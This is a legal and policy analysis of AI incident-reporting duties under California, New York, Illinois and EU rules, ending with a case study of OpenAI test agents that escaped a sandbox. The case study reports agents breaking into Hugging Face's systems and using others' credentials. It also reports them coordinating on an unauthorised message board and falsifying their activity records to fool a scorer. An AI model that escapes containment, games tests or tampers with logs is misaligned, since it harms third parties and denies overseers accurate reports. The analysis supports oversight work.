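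The sponsors presented the bill's narrowness as an advantage even before September. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, praised its "tightly defined set of critical safety incidents" in July, when thefts were still reportable without harm. They also had a political reason to compromise, because Newsom had vetoed Wiener's more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* (2025), analysts expected SB 53 to fare better because it relied on disclosure instead of engineering mandates. Anthropic supported the final bill while acknowledging that no major legislation is perfect. It argued that without the bill's transparency requirements, competition could push companies to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

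### New York's two versions

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change, but after the governor had signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it the following year. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains that version, which used the term "safety incident". A developer had to report any known case of "critical harm", and also any of the following events if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

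- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of the model's weights
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. The December version had a higher casualty threshold than California's act, but it required only evidence of increased risk, so it could apply to all four kinds of event before anyone was hurt. It had no category for deception, although a model that deceived its developer would often also have acted autonomously or caused a control to fail.

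The evidence requirement could still have caused disputes about the invented theft. If the developer's own tests had shown that the stolen model could help someone build a biological weapon, the theft would have been fairly clear evidence of increased risk. With a less capable model, the company could have argued that the theft did not show increased risk. It could also have relied on a clause under which harm by other people counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was a foreseeable, probable consequence and reasonably preventable. A company that had ignored warnings about its security would have found that argument difficult.

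Hochul had opened the negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with nearly the exact text of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back the 72-hour deadline and gained a dedicated oversight office. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have covered companies based on their spending on computing instead of their revenue. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, but the bill's definition of an incident was narrowed to match California's.

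Hochul signed the amendment, S 8828, on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The amendment repealed the December text and adopted California's four categories, including both injury conditions. The December text was due to take effect in mid-March, 90 days after it became law, so it was probably in force for only about a week, if at all.

### Illinois and the shared definition

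Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same four categories and the same definition of catastrophic risk. At the signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have been passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois. Because the definition is the same, a developer can use one internal procedure to decide whether an event is reportable in all three states, but a theft that falls outside the definition in one state also falls outside it in the others.

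Illinois' main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers. The auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor might notice that a company had no working procedure for doing so. But the audit isn't designed to find incidents that a company failed to report.

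The three laws differ more in their deadlines and administration.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
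| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Duty to report begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| First annual report on incidents | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

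The Illinois starting date comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which says most of the act takes effect then and the rules on frameworks and audits follow later. Under the "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois, a company can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. In all three states, a company can amend its report when it learns more.

The 24-hour rule doesn't cover thefts that haven't yet hurt anyone, because it applies only when an event that already meets the definition of a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk. If a developer learned that thieves planned to use its stolen model in an attack the next day, and nobody had been hurt yet, the rule wouldn't require it to warn anyone. The rule works better for deception, which can meet the definition before any harm occurs. Urgent reports go to whichever authority is appropriate, such as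 the police, and not necessarily to the office that handles ordinary reports.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. These penalties wouldn't apply to a start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money but earns less than that.

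### Four fields and no harm data

All three laws require a reporting mechanism with the same four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Illinois law is slightly inconsistent, because its mechanism must include all four fields but its sentence on what developers must disclose lists only the first three. California added the internal-use field late, and New York's December version did not include it.

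None of these fields is specifically for harm, so the form could record a theft of model weights that caused no harm. These states don't require anyone to report such a theft, because their reporting requirement depends on harm.

The brevity also has drawbacks. No separate field covers which model was involved, whether the thieves still have the weights, or whether the developer has regained control. A careful developer would include this in the plain statement, but others could leave it out. The report also has no severity scale, so an agency that wanted to compare incidents by severity would have to read the reports and rate them itself.

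The four fields are a minimum, so an agency can probably ask for more. California already accepts reports through an online portal hosted by its Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page that leads to the portal, explains that developers and members of the public can use it to submit incident reports confidentially. The form's questions are inside the portal. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, New York's office will have the power to issue rules and regulations, which it could perhaps use to add fields.

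A developer could also voluntarily report a theft that hasn't injured anyone, but the confidentiality rules may discourage this. California exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law. Such a theft isn't a critical safety incident, so this exemption might not protect the report, although other exemptions might. California's act encourages developers to report critical safety incidents with less powerful models, but it doesn't similarly encourage them to report events that don't meet the injury condition.

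### Internal-use summaries, whistleblowers and annual reports

States can still learn about some dangers before anyone is hurt. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. A company can specify another reasonable schedule in California, but in New York the office must agree to it. The companies' published frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, so a summary is a natural place to mention a model that tampered with its monitoring.

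These summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports, however. They describe a company's assessment of a risk, and the company could rate it as low without mentioning an event that suggests it is high. A quarterly schedule is also far too slow for a theft, where the first few days matter most. California's July text would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites. The September amendments replaced publication with confidential summaries, and the industry groups still objected that quarterly reporting was unnecessary.

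Employees could also report incidents. California protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer could therefore have legal protection for disclosing a model theft that the company had no duty to report. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the September amendments removed contractors from it.

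The public will learn about incidents mainly from annual reports. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. The committee's analysis describes this as a duty to publish, although the act mentions only sending the report to the Legislature and the governor. Reports from New York and Illinois will also include recommendations for updating their laws, which could include changes to the definition of a critical safety incident.

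With so few frontier developers and such a narrow definition, the first reports may contain very few incidents or none. A count of zero could mean either that nobody stole a frontier model that year or that several thefts occurred and no developer connected any of them to an injury.

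## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the hypothetical theft more directly than any of the state laws do. But the code is only a way of complying with the AI Act, and the act's definition of a serious incident lists harms and does not include theft.

### Who has to report

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the EU market. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models*, providers must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a company that reports a theft may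 be giving the AI Office evidence that its security broke the law.

A recital in the code, as published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice, in its article *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

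Signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show they comply with the act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that hasn't signed must still report serious incidents, but it hasn't agreed to the code's deadlines or its list of reportable events. The act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

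Commitment 9, on reporting, applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model goes on the market. On this wording, the code covers the theft of an unreleased model, which Article 73 doesn't cover. The act is less clear. Its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market, so a company could argue that it has no duties for a model it has never released.

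### The deadlines

Measure 9.3 of the code sets the deadline for an initial report according to what the model's involvement led to:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights, whether by the model or by someone else
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

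Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has to report if it suspects that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the outcome, even without proof. Companies can miss these deadlines in "exceptional circumstances", which the code doesn't specify.

The five-day category has no counterpart in Article 73, so the drafters seem to have added it deliberately for general-purpose models. Under it, a company has less time to report a theft of weights than a death, which makes sense if the purpose is to act before the thieves use the weights.

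The company probably can't avoid the deadline by arguing that the theft was minor. The code doesn't define a "serious" cybersecurity breach, but it lists exfiltration of weights after the word "including", which the glossary says introduces "the minimum required by the term referred to". Any exfiltration of weights should therefore count as a serious breach. The glossary's definition of exfiltration also covers "associated assets", and unauthorised access is enough, without proof that the thieves got a complete copy.

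After the initial report, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It can combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadlines for the first incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

When a model has been stolen, it is difficult to say when this process ends. Under the glossary, a company has resolved an incident once it has adopted measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A company that can't find the stolen copy could still repair its security, assess what the thieves might do and declare the incident resolved. The AI Office might reply that the risk remains as long as the thieves have the copy. On that view, the company would owe an update every four weeks indefinitely.

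### The act's definition of a serious incident

The code doesn't require an injury before a provider must report stolen model weights, but the AI Act may require some form of harm. Article 3(49) of the act, which Article 73 also relies on, defines a "serious incident" by four harmful outcomes, and a cybersecurity breach isn't one of them. Under the code's glossary, where the code uses a term from Article 3, the act's definition applies and prevails over any competing interpretation.

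A company could therefore argue that a theft is reportable only if it leads to one of the four outcomes. On this reading, the five-day category only shortens the deadline for reporting breaches that also cause one of those outcomes. For example, a company would have to report a breach that seriously damaged property within five days instead of 15. The Commission reads the phrase "widespread infringement" in Article 73 in much the same way.

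This reading fits the glossary but not Measure 9.3, which lists cybersecurity breaches as outcomes in their own right, alongside deaths and infrastructure failures. It would also make the mention of exfiltration nearly useless, because the theft of a model rarely hurts anyone within five days. The code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and early reports of stolen models serve that aim.

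The act's definition also fits general-purpose models awkwardly. It concerns an incident or malfunction "of an AI system", while Article 55 and the code concern models. Stored weights aren't a working AI system, so a strictly literal reading could exclude thefts of weights, whatever harm followed. That would be strange for a law that requires companies to guard their models, and it suggests that the definition needs some adjustment before anyone can apply it to Article 55.

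A company could also argue that the theft counts as serious harm to its property, which is on the act's own list. The draft guidance on Article 73 makes this argument difficult. The European Commission (2025) excluded the Article 55 duty from that guidance, but the guidance's test for property damage may still be persuasive because both duties rely on the same definition.

A company that has signed the code should expect to report the theft, because the broader reading is the more natural one for signatories. A company that hasn't signed has to follow only the act and has a much better case for not reporting. Even to fine a signatory for failing to report, the Commission would probably have to show a breach of Article 55, not just of the code.

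### Whether a stolen model is "involved"

Another possible objection to reporting a theft by an outsider is that Measure 9.3 applies only if "the involvement of their model (directly or indirectly) led to" the breach. A model is clearly involved if it copies its own weights to an outside server, or if it runs the company's coding assistant and an attacker tricks the assistant into fetching the files. But if a hacker copies the weights with a stolen password, the model does nothing, so the measure may not apply.

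The act's recitals partly support the company. Under the European Commission's *Recital 115*, a provider must report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". A theft from storage does not clearly count as either. Measure 9.3 also refers to a "causal relationship" between the model and the breach, which fits an attack by a model better than an attack on one.

The code's definition of exfiltration, which expressly includes access or transfer by "an unauthorised actor", is a strong argument for the other side. If a model counted as involved only when it did something, most thefts by outsiders would not be reportable, and that part of the definition would add little to the reporting duty. Treating a stolen model as involved in its own theft, as one would a stolen car, makes more sense. The Commission could settle the point with brief guidance.

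### The Commission's report template

The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its fields follow the nine items in Measure 9.2. The initial report must include the first seven, and the final report must include all nine. A company reporting the invented theft might fill in the fields as follows.

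| Field | Possible entry for the theft |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | The weekend of the transfer |
| 2. Resulting harm, and the victim or affected group | No injuries known; the company has lost exclusive control of its weights |
| 3. Chain of events | How the intruder reached the machine, and what left the network |
| 4. Model involved | Name and version |
| 5. Material setting out the model's involvement | A description of the network and access logs |
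| 6. The company's response | Closed the connection, replaced passwords, called the police |
| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Warn likely targets and help trace the copy |
| 8. Root-cause analysis | The security failure; no model outputs to describe |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | Any earlier attempts that seem connected |

Most of this works well. The template allows for far more information than the four fields in the state laws, and the recommendations field is particularly useful after a theft. A company that knows its model is good at finding software flaws could suggest which organisations the authorities should warn first.

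The second field is the hardest to fill in. The company could name itself as the victim, but that has the same weakness as ticking property damage on the OECD form. The people the thieves might attack don't belong under "affected group", because nothing has affected them yet.

Companies have to provide the information only to the best of their knowledge, and must state in the report which information is still missing. This helps with missing facts, but the theft may have no victim outside the company. Writing "unknown" would then imply that someone may already have been hurt, while "none" would raise the question of whether the theft was a serious incident under the act. The most accurate entry would name the company as the victim of the theft and state that it knows of no other harm or affected group as of the date of the report.

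The template has no separate field for potential harm. The company can use its recommendations or its account of events to explain what the thieves could do with the model, but the code doesn't require it to. The code also doesn't specifically require the company to report how much of the model the thieves took, whether they can run it, or whether they still have it. A company could answer every item truthfully and still leave the AI Office unsure how dangerous the theft was.

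The root-cause field requires a description of the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that helped produce them, but a hacker's theft of model weights may involve neither. The field also covers "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", which is more useful for reporting a theft because the code counts security measures among those mitigations.

The template also appears to lack a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. One would expect such a field, act legal remarks, because companies must report in stages. The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has one. Without such a field, an official who receives several reports about the same theft would have to work out their order from the dates and contents.

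### Deception, failed safeguards and near misses

Under Measure 9.3, a company must report a model's deception only if it leads to one of the outcomes that have a deadline. The code defines deception more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition covers behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in "others", who need not be the model's developer, and includes evading oversight during an evaluation. It doesn't require any increase in catastrophic risk.

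California's deception category might cover the model that secretly edited its monitoring program, even if no one had been hurt. Under the code, the developer would have to report it only if it led to something like a cyberattack or a serious injury. The code does require developers to report stolen model weights even if no harm has resulted, while California requires a report only if the theft led to harm.

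If the deception did lead to a reportable incident, the developer would naturally describe it in the root-cause analysis. The full analysis isn't due until the final report, though companies must include whatever they have learned so far in the intermediate reports. If a model deceived its developer and broke into another company's servers, and the developer took three months to resolve the incident, the full analysis might not reach the AI Office until about five months after the break-in. A careful developer would mention the deception earlier, when reporting the chain of events.

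The failure of a safety control also isn't reportable in itself, for example when a software error disables a model's pathogen filter. If an intruder disables the filter, the company may have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it could dispute whether the breach was serious, which would be harder if the model's weights had been exfiltrated. Loss of control isn't a trigger for reporting either. A model that attacks outside servers falls under "cyberattacks", but one that keeps running on the developer's own machines after an order to stop may not fit any reporting category.

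Near misses never trigger a report. They appear only in the ninth item of an incident report, as data on patterns that the company can reasonably connect to the incident. For example, a company that stops a theft just before the first file leaves its network doesn't have to tell the AI Office. If thieves later succeed by the same route, the failed attempt becomes relevant to the report on that theft.

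Companies must still consider near misses internally. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that companies should take near misses into account when identifying systemic risks. A near miss can also require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its model report. The AI Office receives these updates, so it may learn of a near miss indirectly, but the company decides whether the event was significant enough to require one.

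Under the code, companies should also keep relevant records before anything serious happens, because the information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they notice an incident. This could matter a great deal for deception, where the evidence may be a few lines in a log. However, the methods the code suggests for finding incidents mostly rely on sources outside the company: police and media reports, social media, research papers and user feedback. These are good ways to find out that a released model has hurt someone, but a theft or a deception during internal use is much more likely to show up in the company's own security and monitoring records.

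### Filings and enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million, far more than the maximum penalties in the American states. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began.

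OpenAI's reports show how uncertain the threshold for reporting is. The company told the AI Office about its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that intrusion reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI also filed a report after its AI agents took over a German website. The agents had used the site for weeks to post messages to one another, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report.

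Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file this report, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages between agents on a dormant wiki are far from serious harm to property. This is a good argument under the act's definition. Under the code, however, taking over someone else's website could count as a cyberattack, which would explain why a company might report it without citing any of the listed harms.

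Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has disclosed when the report arrived or which provision it relied on, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline or whether it thought the deadline applied. The takeover happened in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

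OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026) and said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission hasn't publicly explained where the act's threshold lies, and the event that OpenAI did report may have fallen below it.

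The AI Office has so far relied mostly on requests for information. It sent the first formal ones to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models, through which it could learn of a theft or a deception that the developer didn't report.

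In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to these incidents. The central question, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether it covers models that escape a testing environment.

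The Commission's later questions were more basic. In November, it asked the two companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission wouldn't have needed to ask for the number if it had a complete set of incident reports.

There is still little official guidance on the reporting duty. In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a detailed legal study of Commitment 8, which covers who is responsible for managing risk inside a company. There appears to be no similar study of Commitment 9, though one could address both the conflict with Article 3(49) and the meaning of "involvement".

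An enforcement case might provide an answer sooner. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month. If the Commission accuses either company of failing to report an incident, it will have to explain what made that incident serious.

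## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion was serious but injured nobody. California's act and the European code were both in effect by then, so their reporting triggers can be checked against this incident.

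### From 8 to 21 July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which work through a task over many steps using software tools. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got past the sandbox's controls and reached the public internet on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to some of the company's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.

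No person told the agents to do this. They were trying to cheat on the test, partly because some of its tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

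Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they linked the two events. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July.

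### Warning signs from May to early July

OpenAI's agents had been behaving in similar ways for about two months. On 12 May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note for other agents on an internal software service, and others soon did the same. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of this internet access and an agent using the software service as a message board.

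On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the internal service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. The service crashed on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service, and they took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day.

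Most of these events had no victim outside OpenAI. The exceptions were in May, when agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts, with login credentials that the users had accidentally exposed online. On 26 May, the agents used some of these credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. This is a problem for any reporting law, because a company can't report an incident that its staff haven't recognised as one.

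### California's injury conditions

Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident clearly don't cover the intrusion, even if both models pass the act's threshold for frontier models.

The agents took code, credentials and data, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI doesn't describe any theft of model weights, so the category for stolen model weights doesn't apply.

The catastrophic-risk category covers harm on a very large scale. The agents' behaviour matches the act's description of how a catastrophe might happen, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below the category's threshold.

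The category for loss of control fits the facts best. For several days, hundreds of agents acted outside the limits OpenAI had set, and OpenAI didn't stop them because it didn't know what they were doing. It was able to shut the tests down once it understood the problem, and its responders began doing so on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. The company could therefore argue that it never lost control, but being able to stop a model is of little use while nobody knows it needs stopping. Whether OpenAI lost control makes no difference under the act, because nobody was hurt.

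The result might have been different under the July 2025 text of the bill, which also counted damage to rights in money or property. Hugging Face could plausibly have claimed such damage, since it had to investigate the intrusion, replace its credentials and repair its systems.

### The deception category before the outside review

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined this category shortly after OpenAI's announcement and concluded that the company arguably had no duty to report. They doubted each of three elements.

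The first question is whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They got around its restrictions and then tried to complete its test with stolen information, which looks deceptive. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena warned that deception is hard to define, especially if the definition depends on an AI agent's intentions.

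The act also excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on another company. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion arguably fell outside this exclusion. This seems right, since otherwise a developer could avoid reporting almost any misbehaviour that happened during a test.

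They considered it hardest to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents' hacking ability makes serious harm more likely, but so do most improvements in AI. The intrusion caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so it was far less severe than the disasters the act describes.

All three elements are also open to the more general objection that a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased the danger to the public until someone has investigated it. Arnold and Llerena point out that incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it before reporting. Otherwise, a company that investigates slowly or not at all could honestly remain unsure whether it has anything to report.

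They also doubted that a mandatory report would have been very informative. In its announcement, OpenAI had already briefly described the event and disclosed that it happened during internal testing. Adding the date and why the incident qualified would have completed California's four fields. The state would still not have learned how strong the sandbox was, how long the agents had been active before anyone noticed, or whether there had been earlier warnings.

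### The emergency office's answer

California's Office of Emergency Services reached the same conclusion. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later told the news site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

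The office's conclusion is easy to defend for the three categories that depend on harm. It is less clear for deception, and the office didn't explain how it assessed that category in either statement quoted by the news site. The later reply is true but doesn't settle the question, because an ordinary hacker breaking into an AI company's payroll system would also be a cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. Here OpenAI's own models did the hacking, which is much closer to the events the legislature had in mind.

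A statement at a hearing also isn't a court's interpretation of the act, but it shows developers how the office that receives their reports understands the threshold. Another developer with a similar incident could cite it as a reason not to file.

Lawmakers were less satisfied. At the same hearing, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

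### The falsified activity records

The report by Wijk and colleagues appeared on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing. It showed that agents had tried to hide what they were doing and had sometimes succeeded, which answered the factual question Arnold and Llerena had left open.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them if they had cheated. At least 20% of the agents whose records the reviewers examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7% of the records contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified to show a different action from the one they had taken. The false entries the reviewers found were all small, obvious tests, but the reviewers couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

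The review also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI originally said that the models were looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, the attack on Hugging Face, though itself closer to burglary than to lying, was part of an effort to deceive.

It is now hard to deny that the agents used deceptive techniques. A false record of one's own actions is deceptive in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI itself calls the agents' attempts to alter or erase their records "deception attempts". But the act has other conditions, and the new evidence meets some of them better than others.

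One of these is that the model must deceive the developer. In the cases the reviewers saw, agents that reasoned about falsifying records always aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a representative example of the most severe cases, an agent proposed a malicious software change and described it misleadingly.

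A false score would mislead OpenAI, because OpenAI uses the scorer to learn what its models can do. A company could argue that its agents deceived a program and not the company, but that argument is weak. An employee who tampers with a time clock deceives the employer, whether or not a manager ever looks at the clock.

It is harder to say whether the deception was meant to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The agents wanted to defeat a check for cheating, which is arguably a form of monitoring, but the reviewers understand that OpenAI had never implemented this check. The agents had inferred its existence from a research paper about the test. The act covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" the developer's controls. An attempt to subvert a nonexistent control is enough if those words describe the model's purpose, but probably not if they require an actual effect on a control.

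OpenAI's account supports the narrower view. The company says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewers' finding that false entries appeared in the records OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different records, or the company may consider a record accurate if it also shows the agent setting up the false entry. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, but neither report makes this clear.

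The agents also defeated the sandbox, which was certainly a control. But they did so mainly by exploiting software flaws, and calling every exploited flaw a deception would stretch the meaning of the word.

The requirement for a materially increased catastrophic risk remains the main obstacle to reporting. Supporters of reporting can point to hundreds of agents that worked together for days, sacrificed their own tasks to help the group and looked for ways to falsify their records. OpenAI describes the intrusion as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and as a critical shift in the security landscape. A company could reply that the false entries were trivial, the agents were pursuing a test score and the models were running without the usual safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI found that its production safeguards could make this kind of behaviour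 over 100 times less likely.

The reply about safeguards isn't very convincing for internal use, because the act covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it, and this model had no such safeguards when it attacked Hugging Face. A developer could still decide in good faith that the incident didn't meet the threshold for reporting. The review doesn't establish a duty to report, but it makes one considerably more plausible than it was in July.

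The September 2025 amendments added the catastrophic-risk requirement to this category. Without that requirement, OpenAI would have found it much harder, once the falsified records came to light, to argue that the incident wasn't reportable.

### Limits on the outside review

OpenAI chose the period that the reviewers could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This excluded the warning signs in May and most of those in June, as well as 19 July, when agents gained broad access to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

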